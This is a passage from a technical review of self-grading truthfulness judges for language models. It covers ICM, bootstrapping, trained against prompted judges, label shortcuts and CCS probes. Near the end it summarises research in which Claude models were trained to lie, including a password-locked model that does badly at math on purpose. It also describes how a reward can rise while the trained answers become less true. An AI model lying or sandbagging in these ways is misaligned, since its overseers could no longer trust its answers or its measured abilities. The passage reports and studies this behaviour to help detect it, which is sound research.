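Here c(i, j) is 1 if the labels on items i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency.

Four answers illustrate an obvious loophole in relying on predictability alone. Two answer "What is the capital of Australia?" (Canberra and Sydney), and two answer "What is the capital of Turkey?" (Ankara and Istanbul). The probabilities in this table are invented.

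| Labelling | Canberra | Sydney | Ankara | Istanbul | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | true | false | true | false | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| Largest city | false | true | false | true | 0.60 | −2.04 |
| All true | true | true | true | true | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| All false | false | false | false | false | 0.95 | −0.21 |

A model that sees three items marked "true" will readily predict "true" for the fourth, regardless of its content. The labellings that carry no information therefore get the highest P(D), followed by the correct labelling and then the "largest city" labelling. The "largest city" labelling is just as orderly as the correct one, and scores lower only because the model associates the word "true" with Canberra more strongly than with Sydney.

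The penalty is meant to exclude the uninformative labellings. "All true" contains two contradictory pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so I(D) = 4. With α = 10, the correct labelling scores higher than "all true" (−4.2 against −6.1). But Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, where "all true" again scores higher than the correct labelling (−14.3 against −21.1). They found in practice that maximising U(D) left many contradictions in place, so the algorithm also repairs contradictions directly.

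Labeling every answer false is harder to exclude. It is consistent with a rule that two different answers cannot both be true, and contradicts only a stricter rule that exactly one of the pair is true. The paper applies the stricter rule to comparisons such as those in Alpaca.

A dataset of 1,000 items has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so trying them all is infeasible for a realistic dataset. ICM therefore uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

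1. Pick a few items, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item. It may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled items that share a rule with labelled ones get 100 times the usual weight.
3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable, with all the other labelled items in the prompt.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent combination of labels for the pair and keep the one with the highest U(D).
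5. Compute Δ, the change in U(D). If Δ is positive, keep the new labels. Otherwise keep them with probability e^(Δ/T).
6. Lower T and return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n) at step n. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 33% chance at the hundredth. Each new item adds a logarithm to P(D) that is zero or negative, so it lowers the total unless it raises the log-probabilities of the other labels by at least as much. A large α magnifies that loss, which explains why Wen and colleagues sometimes had to reduce it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

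Choosing how many examples to label at random at the start also involves a trade-off. With none, the model has no examples and performs near chance. Labelling the whole set at random often leaves the search stuck with a bad set of labels. Starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, because later steps can correct them.

### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training items per dataset, fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on the labels, and measured accuracy on separate test items. The GSM8K model had 8 billion weights and the others had 70 billion. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same pretrained models on gold labels and, separately, on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For Alpaca, they used labels from one human annotator per item instead of gold labels.

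| Dataset | Gold or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% | 65.2% |

Zero-shot prompting of the same pretrained models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K. The Alpaca test labels are majority votes of four people, so ICM beat single annotators at predicting what a group of annotators would say, which is a weaker result than outperforming people at the task itself. With the smaller Llama model, ICM did moderately worse than gold labels on TruthfulQA.

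The blog posts are closer to the case where human labels are unavailable or bad. Five recruits labelled the training examples with 53.8% accuracy, little better than chance, and scored 60% on the test posts. ICM and gold labels both reached about 80%, so using the recruits' labels instead would have made the judge worse.

How well ICM's labels work in a prompt depends on more than their accuracy. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and prompts with these labels did substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, so that even the mistakes follow a pattern the model can use. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reported a similar result for predicting the opinions of different groups. Examples labelled by ICM worked as well as human-labelled ones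 on two benchmarks, although the ICM labels were less accurate for some of the groups. Labels that work well despite their mistakes are useful for prompting, but the mistakes would be hard to notice, since a judge can learn a wrong pattern as easily as a right one.

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues had a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned the model on those labels to make a reward model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of math, coding and instruction following, and scored the results with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus.

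The two assistants scored equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat. Another model assigned these scores, which measure overall quality, and truthfulness is only part of that.

On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the ICM reward model chose the better reply 79% of the time. It beat a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000. The difference was clearest on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% and most of the others were near chance.

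In an earlier version of the work, from June 2025, Anthropic reported that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart and had a better reward model. This advantage over human supervision disappeared with the stronger model and plenty of good labels.

### Replication, leakage and collapse

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of scores so close to those of gold labels. They reran the experiments, copied the data into a new file without the labels, and had a co-author replicate the findings on a Claude model with separate code. Others have since applied the method to moral judgements with Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo 2 models (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). With some exceptions, fine-tuning on the method's labels matched or beat fine-tuning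 on human labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues had more trouble when they ran the official code with settings that the original authors confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would fix this, but a developer can find the peak only by checking against gold labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

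They also found that ICM needs a lot of compute. Each step recalculates the probability of every label in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping, with prompts that grew to 128 examples, labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate flaw. The paper gives the consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used was based on the answer key. Answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they did not. For example, one TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the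 rule requires them to have the same label. A judge that can identify London as a capital will then mark Saint Petersburg false as well, even if it cannot estimate Saint Petersburg's size.

The rule reveals which answers belong together, though not which group is true, and that can raise accuracy a lot. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. Its nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels is also suspect, because GPT-4o labelled each answer without seeing the groups. The GSM8K and Alpaca results do not have this problem. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their numbers comparable, so their TruthfulQA scores with consistency are inflated as well.

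The best simple method combined bootstrapping with consistency. It recovered 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot and gold labels when used for prompting, and 91–99% when used for fine-tuning, in which the model labels 512 items, trains on them and then labels the next 512. Fine-tuning recovered 62–96% even when the training labels came from random few-shot prompts.

Those figures are for training sets of about 2,000 items. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and with about 30,000 items, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, barely above chance, within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once at the start prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. ICM was not tested at this size. The paper's hypothesis is that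 a large fine-tuning run teaches the model new things, whereas elicitation only brings out what it already has. If so, label-free methods match gold labels only when gold labels are scarce, and using them would save a developer the cost of about 2,000 labels.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, saw a similar rise and fall with written answers instead of true/false labels. A Llama model with 1 billion weights answered 100 math problems, then repeatedly rewrote individual answers with other questions and answers in the prompt. Over 100 runs, accuracy averaged 25% at the start, 46% at each run's best round (usually around the twentieth), and 36% by the fortieth. The gain was real, since accuracy on unseen problems also rose, from roughly 30% to 40%. But choosing the best round again requires gold labels. Some runs without a correction that pulled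 the model back toward its original behaviour settled on a narrow set of bad answers.

### Which part of ICM does the work

Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability. When they removed the consistency rules, the best runs were often as good as before, but more runs gave every item the same label. This happened almost every time on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA.

Shrivastava and colleagues, however, came close to ICM's results with simple methods that never compute P(D). They conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful ingredients, and that random examples already provide much of the gain. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who supervised follow-up experiments reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating the project, thought that consistency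 and the word naming the concept, such as "truthfulness", mattered much more.

The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment fits this view better than the paper's own. It used a scaled-up variant of ICM because the version described above could not handle thousands of long replies. The variant labels the data zero-shot, fixes contradictions in favour of the most confident verdict, splits the data into parts, relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the others, and then repeats. It has no score U(D) and no rule for rejecting labels, so it is much closer to bootstrapping with consistency than to the annealing search. It produced the strongest practical result in the paper.

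But leaving P(D) out of the algorithm does not remove predictability from the process, as Shrivastava and colleagues note themselves. A bootstrapped label is one that the model found probable given the labels in its prompt. Qiu and colleagues make the connection precise. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the earlier answers)

In the simplest form of bootstrapping, the model answers questions one at a time, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next. The only difference from mutual predictability is that each answer depends on the earlier answers rather than on all the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that this procedure approximately samples sets of answers according to their coherence, so more coherent sets come up more often. The proof assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of prompts.

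A coherent set of answers may not include the ones that are most likely individually. In an example from the same paper, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, also at 35%. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, while 30% put mayonnaise on both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair. Similarly, bootstrapping can overturn a verdict that looked right in isolation if it doesn't fit the others, and the change can be an improvement or a mistake.

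The annealing search therefore seems unnecessary, but some pressure toward mutually consistent labels is probably needed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses bootstrapping as its prompting method because it produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Bootstrapping was unreliable in the paper's stress tests, as was every other method tested. A developer following Greenblatt's scheme could start with bootstrapping and add whatever consistency rules the questions allow. The rules have to come from the content of the answers, though, and for free-form questions like TruthfulQA's, deciding which answers contradict each other takes some judgement.

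### The size and type of the judge

The choice of model may matter as much as the choice of method. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, examines seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including holding inconsistent beliefs. The post measures inconsistency by having a judge model predict each of a model's answers from its answers to other questions. It reports that larger judges improve this measure if they are pretrained models, but make it worse if they are instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow instructions and please users.

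In the experiment behind this finding, Qiu and colleagues had eight chat models answer a set of open-ended research questions, then used judges of various sizes from the Qwen3 family to measure how coherent each model's answers were. They compared coherence with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Small judges of every type performed about equally well. As the judges grew, coherence agreed more closely with the ratings for pretrained judges and less closely for instruction-tuned ones. Reasoning models fell in between.

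The post describes this as a result about "consistency optimization", but the experiment involved no training. It measured a correlation across eight models, and the ratings reflect voters' preferences, which are only loosely related to truth. The post's explanation is also a little awkward. It suggests that pretraining aims at truth and instruction tuning at human preference, so a larger instruction-tuned judge has more capacity for irrelevant matters such as style. But pretraining teaches a model to predict text, including myths, and a judge tuned to human preference might have been expected to agree better with human votes. Still, the finding gives a developer some reason to make the examples with a pretrained model even if the policy is a chat model. Most of the successes with ICM and bootstrapping also came from pretrained models.

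The post also reports whether training on one measure improved the others. Training for consistency made answers to conceptual questions less confused, but no training on measures other than forecasting accuracy improved forecasts of real events, which can be checked against the outcomes.

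## Prompted judges compared with fine-tuned judges

A developer who has labeled answers can fine-tune a judge on them, as Lin and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, instead of putting a few in a prompt. Fine-tuning takes more work, but the resulting judge may give a more accurate reward.

Training on labelled answers sets a judge's threshold for calling an answer false. A prompted judge may rank answers well and still call far too many of them false, and labels correct this by showing how often answers are false. Labels also define what counts as true. An instruction to mark true answers does not specify how to grade a joke, a horoscope or a half-right answer, but several thousand graded examples settle most such cases. Training can also change the network's features, the internal numbers it computes from a text, so that they carry more information about correctness. A few-shot prompt can help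 set the threshold and define what counts as true, but it cannot improve the features as training can.

### GPT-judge

The TruthfulQA grader, GPT-judge, is a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on questions, answers and true/false labels. About 6,900 of the answers were the benchmark's reference answers. The other 15,500 or so came from the models under test, and the researchers labeled these themselves. GPT-judge's score for an answer is the probability it gives to the token "yes".

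TruthfulQA tested whether GPT-judge could grade unfamiliar models by training versions of it on every model family but one and comparing their verdicts with human ones on the family left out. The paper summarises the accuracy as 90–96%, but the full results range from 80% to 96%. The appendix also compares GPT-judge with three automatic metrics. Each metric finds the true and false reference answers closest to the model's answer, and checks which of the two is closer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEURT is a trained measure of similarity in meaning, and GPT-3-Sim is another fine-tuned GPT-3 that predicts whether two answers are equivalent. The table shows how often each agreed with the human verdict.

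| Answers from | Always "false" | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-3-Sim | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 80% | 89% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Largest GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 42% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Largest GPT-3, long answers | 64% | 67% | 68% | 71% | 80% |
| Largest UnifiedQA | 46% | 68% | 71% | 67% | 91% |
| Human participant | 6% | 72% | 72% | 81% | 90% |

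The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the largest GPT-3 was wrong so often that labeling every answer false would have scored 80%. The UnifiedQA result is better evidence that the judge had learned something general about answers, because UnifiedQA has a different architecture and writes very different answers.

GPT-judge was more accurate than metrics that use the reference answers, even though its input is only the question and the answer. But its training data included every question, along with the reference answers. Lin and colleagues built it only to grade TruthfulQA, so it didn't need to handle new questions. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can grade its own answers, since it has to do so without having been given reference answers.

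GPT-judge was weakest on long or qualified answers. It marked as false an answer that jokingly named the Loch Ness Monster before giving the Atlantic salmon. It also rejected a correct explanation of why astronauts float even though gravity reaches the space station. In a benchmark total, true answers marked false can partly offset false answers marked true. On the smallest GPT-Neo model, GPT-judge disagreed with the humans on about 17% of answers, yet its estimate of the truthful share was only two percentage points too high. In training, each answer gets its own grade, so a consistent bias against qualified answers would teach the model to avoid them.

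Some researchers who test on TruthfulQA now prompt a judge instead of training one. In *TRACESTEER*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, to grade truthfulness and informativeness.

### Shortcuts in the labels

A fine-tuned judge learns whatever predicts its labels, which may not be truth. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well a classifier can tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones by style alone. They used the benchmark's newer two-option version, which has 790 questions with one true and one false answer each. They computed six features of each answer, including the number of negations, the rate of hedging words and the word count. A logistic regression on these features, without access to the question, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly.

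The number of negations was the classifier's most important feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Many of the questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer often denies something. The classifier's AUROC was 0.715, about the same as the 0.71 GPT-4.1 scored when Kapikiran and colleagues had it grade its own TruthfulQA answers. The two tests used different answers, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a judge can apparently reach that level on the reference answers without any knowledge of the world.

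In some other datasets, the six features reveal much more about which answers are correct. They reach an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set of correct and invented answers, where the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A judge trained on HaluEval could therefore do very well by measuring length.

Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a Qwen3-4B model, fine-tuned on TruthfulQA's answer options without the questions, reached 83%. Some of that score may reflect real knowledge, since a model can use the fact that vampires don't exist to reject advice on staking them, even without the question. But style may have inflated the scores of judges fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, including the 92% that Wen and colleagues obtained with gold labels. A prompted judge has far fewer labelled answers to learn such a pattern from. Namjoo and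 colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern, leaving 476 questions on which the six features score an AUROC of only 0.528. Comparing trained and prompted judges on that subset would be fairer.

### Training on a thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting alone doesn't produce reliable confidence scores. They worked with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion weights, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. The training set was a sample of about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, with each model's answers marked correct or incorrect. They compared three designs for a judge:

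- **Probe** leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network on the features from its last layer.
- **LoRA** also trains low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the language model, so the features themselves can change.
- **LoRA + Prompt** trains the adapters but asks a question in words, and the judge replies with one token for "no" or another for "yes". This is P(True) with trained weights.

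The main test was MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form where the models had to write their own answers. The probe alone beat the prompted baselines on the multiple-choice form, but good results on the open-ended form required training the features and posing the question in words. A pretrained model's features may therefore encode truth, but not in a form that a small network can easily extract.

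Averaged over the six models, the trained judges had an expected calibration error of 10.8% and an AUROC of 0.716. Their training included a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. Without the penalty, the calibration error rose to 29.9%, while the AUROC fell only to 0.702.

Fine-tuning a judge on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as using 20,000, and the benefit of extra answers shrank after about 5,000. For written answers, GPT-3.5 did the grading by comparing each answer with the answer key. The judges learned from these grades even though they were noisy: in a check on five subjects, accuracy estimates based on them differed from human estimates by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

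Kapoor and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts for their prompted baselines, asking either whether the answer was true or for a confidence as a percentage. More capable models were no better calibrated, and their AUROC was only slightly higher. The best prompted model did much worse than the weakest trained one, Llama 2 7B. But the study didn't test a few-shot judge, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that twenty graded examples fix much of the calibration problem. Two studies with Llama 3.1 models allow a rough comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues reached about 68% with sixteen gold-labelled examples in the prompt, and Wen and colleagues reached 78% by fine-tuning on gold labels.

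Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the judges had learned. They kept the correct/incorrect labels but replaced the model's answers with other, incorrect ones, so that only the question could predict the label. A judge trained this way still did about as well as the probe, though much worse than a judge trained on the real answers. So part of a trained judge's score is an estimate of how hard the question is. This estimate helps a developer decide which questions the model should decline, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

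A trained judge also works on other models' answers. Mistral 7B was better at detecting Llama 2 7B's errors than Llama 2 7B itself was. The judge in Greenblatt's scheme therefore doesn't have to be a copy of the policy. One good judge could grade several policies, including ones whose weights the developer can't see.

### New tasks and new answers

In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, trained judges carried over fairly well to unfamiliar subjects. The training data contained no programming tasks, yet on 62 easy programming problems the AUROC for Mistral 7B rose from 0.66 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.85 with a trained judge. For Llama 2 7B it rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but that increase means little because the model solved only two of the problems. Calibration improved a lot for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two models.

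Kadavath and colleagues had less success with a related classifier that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from their largest model and trained the classifier to predict the share that were correct. The classifier can't judge particular answers, but its results show how training on one kind of question carries over to others. The table gives AUROC for a classifier trained only on TriviaQA and for one trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions.

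| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia classifier did even better on arithmetic than on trivia, but it was not much better than guessing on Lambada, where the model fills in the last word of a passage. It gave low scores to nearly every Lambada question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. Neither classifier was trained on GSM8K, so the improvement on GSM8K came purely from more varied training data. Larger models also generalised better.

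A judge can also fail when the questions stay the same but the answers change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a math problem. The training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42–50%. With all three training methods, every judge did worse on the newer models' answers. Retraining on the newer answers helped, and judges trained on those did fairly well on the older ones. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

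Self-training produces the same kind of shift, because the policy's answers change as it learns. A judge trained only on the policy's early answers would gradually go out of date unless the developer collected new labels. Some of the drop that Singh and colleagues measured may occur because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, which would also affect a prompted judge.

### Prompted and trained judges on the same test

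Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) directly compared prompted and fine-tuned judges in *HARPO*. They used RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from source texts, in which human annotators marked every passage the source does not support. The judge is given the source, which makes the task easier than judging truth from memory. The task also measures whether the source supports a response, not whether the response is true, so a response that repeats an error in the source passes.

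Qwen3-4B was trained as a judge in two ways. One used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the labels, and the other used reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge for a correct verdict and for marking the right passages. The training data covered summaries and question answering but not the third task, turning structured data into text.

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged responses that were unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful responses that the judge flagged) using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

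| Judge | Summaries | Question answering | Data to text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 65.8 | 54.7 | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 66.1 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 67.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 58.2 | 49.3 | 86.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.6 | 47.2 | 81.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 60.3 | 51.7 | 82.5 | 68.5 |
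| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 48.2 | 42.0 | 79.3 | 61.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the judge worse overall. It gained 16 points on question answering and lost 20 on the task missing from its training data, where it overlooked almost half of the unfaithful responses. Reinforcement learning kept most of the gain and gave up little elsewhere, but it beat the plain prompt by only 3.5 points. (The paper's overall precision and recall for the prompted Qwen3-4B, 60.9% and 80.7%, would give an F1 of 69.4 instead of 74.6. Its scores on the separate tasks fit the higher figure better.)

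The larger prompted models all had lower F1 scores than the small judge trained with reinforcement learning, mainly because they flagged too many faithful responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 99% of the unfaithful responses, but only 45% of the responses it flagged were unfaithful. The trained judge had 72% recall and 86% precision. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a response, so the lower scores could mean that the large models rank responses badly or only that they are too strict. Being too strict would hardly matter for choosing between two answers.

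*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers are inconsistent. On factual questions, fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights as a judge cut this score from 0.56 to 0.25, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), which checks truthfulness against a reference answer, concludes that most specialised judge models are too limited for general use.

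These results don't settle whether stronger models have narrowed the gap between prompting and training, because the tasks, models and measures all differ. Kapoor and colleagues found a large gap that better models barely reduced. Yu and colleagues found a small gap for Qwen3-4B but larger gaps for bigger prompted models, and their comparison included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer prompted judges leave little room for improvement on clear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified answers as accurate or not with 96–97% accuracy overall, but only 60–70% on ambiguous items. With the basic prompt, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous items. A longer prompt raised accuracy on those items from 62% to 66% but lowered it from 98% to 94% on items with near agreement. Labels may still help with the ambiguous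 cases, where somebody has to decide what counts as accurate.

### Doing without labels

Training on human labels ends the scheme's independence from human supervision. As with few-shot examples, that matters most on questions that people can't check.

Prompted judges can depend on human labels too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled texts to revise its grading prompt until the judge's scores matched the labels more closely. It then used human labels to choose Kimi K3 from several models as the judge. The model's weights never changed, but hundreds of human labels influenced the prompt and the choice of judge.

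In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how well a judge can detect lies without any labels from the task. They define lies as statements the model believes to be false. They used five settings in which Claude models lie. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers when the user seems to have harmful intentions. In another, they had trained the model to do badly at math unless the prompt contained a password.

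Asking the model whether its own statements were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and the method worked even on models trained to lie. When the researchers showed the password-locked model its own solutions, still without giving it the password, its verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.87. Adding 128 examples of honest behaviour to the prompt left the average at 0.82, though these examples showed a model answering questions about its hidden goals rather than graded statements.

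The best method scored 0.88. It fine-tuned the model on general honesty data, such as admissions of earlier lies, then prompted it to classify its statements. Claude Sonnet 3.7 generated the training data, so the improvement required no human labels. This kind of fine-tuning could suit a self-grading judge because it aims to make the model report what it already knows.

However, Wang and colleagues chose settings where they had evidence that the model knew the truth. Many ordinary wrong answers come from ignorance, and the same question would probably detect those less well. The lower scores that Kapikiran and colleagues measured suggest this.

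## What the grade measures: truth, common belief or something else

The central objection to self-grading is that a model trained on human text may report what people would call true, even when the developer asks what is true. The two usually match, because most of what people write about everyday facts is true. They differ for misconceptions, which are the errors a truthfulness reward is most needed to correct.

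A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its grades measure truth or common belief. If popular opinion is right on 95 questions out of 100, a judge that perfectly predicts popular opinion is 95% accurate, but it is wrong on all five questions where popular opinion is wrong.

### How policy and judge come to share a falsehood

Many people believe that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds, though goldfish can remember things for months. Suppose a policy outputs "a few seconds" 70% of the time and "months" 30% of the time. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possible judges. It assumes that training continues until the policy always gives the higher-scoring answer.

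| Judge reports | P(True) of "a few seconds" | P(True) of "months" | Average reward before | Average reward after | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 100% |

The reward rises in both cases. With the first judge, the policy stops giving the true answer, which it used to give 30% of the time, but a developer who watches only the reward would think the training had worked.

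Both copies of the model were trained on the same text about goldfish, so whatever makes the policy output "a few seconds" also tends to make the judge grade it as true. The judge's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is true. Using another company's model as the judge may not help much with misconceptions, because large models are trained on many of the same web pages.

### The reply that models know the correction

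The web also contains articles that debunk the goldfish myth, and a model trained on the web has probably learned both the myth and the correction. It may respond to a casual question with text typical of casual conversation, but to a request to check a claim with text typical of a fact-check. If so, asking the model to check the claim is often enough to get the correction.

Earlier results partly support this. GPT-4.1 graded its own TruthfulQA answers well above chance. A judge that always rated the myths as true could not have done so. But Qwen2.5-7B did much worse on TruthfulQA than on science questions, and TinyLlama tended to grade wrong TruthfulQA answers higher than correct ones.

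Success on famous myths would still not show that a judge reports truth, because experts have published the corrections. A judge that predicts expert opinion would pass too. The two views, and this third possibility, predict different results on different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Judge reports common belief | Judge reports expert opinion | Judge reports what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
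| Ordinary fact | Right | Right | Right |
| Popular myth with a published correction | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Mistake that experts share, despite contrary evidence in the training text | Wrong | Wrong | Possibly right |
| Fact on which the training text has no evidence | Unreliable | Unreliable | Should be unsure |

For an everyday assistant, a judge that reflects expert opinion would be much better than one that repeats myths. It would be less useful for overseeing a model that can answer questions more accurately than experts can.

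Tests of mistakes that experts share are rare, because researchers need an answer key that people could not have produced by judgement. The blog-post task that Wen and colleagues used comes close. Its answer key came from what the bloggers reported about themselves, and the model picked out the man's post far more often than people did. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because a model that only predicted people's guesses should not have beaten them by so much. However, the pretraining text presumably contains many other writers who mention their sex, so the model could learn links between style and author that readers miss. Those links were in the text itself, where a language model has an advantage. A false medical belief that nearly every source repeats would be a harder test.

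### Searching for truth inside the network

Researchers have tried to extract information about truth from a model's activations by training a probe on them, instead of asking the model for a verdict. Kapoor and colleagues trained their probe on graded answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without true/false labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

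1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the obvious difference between the two groups, which is the final word.
4. Train the probe to give the versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

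loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second penalizes giving 0.5 to everything. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

The trained probe sorts the answers into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Researchers usually decide this by comparing both possible labelings with the answer key and keeping the more accurate one.

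Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting knowledge. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let the probe output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the same as for a perfect truth detector. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still favour truth. According to the paper, which feature the probe learns depends on which is most prominent in the activations, and that isn't guaranteed to be truth.

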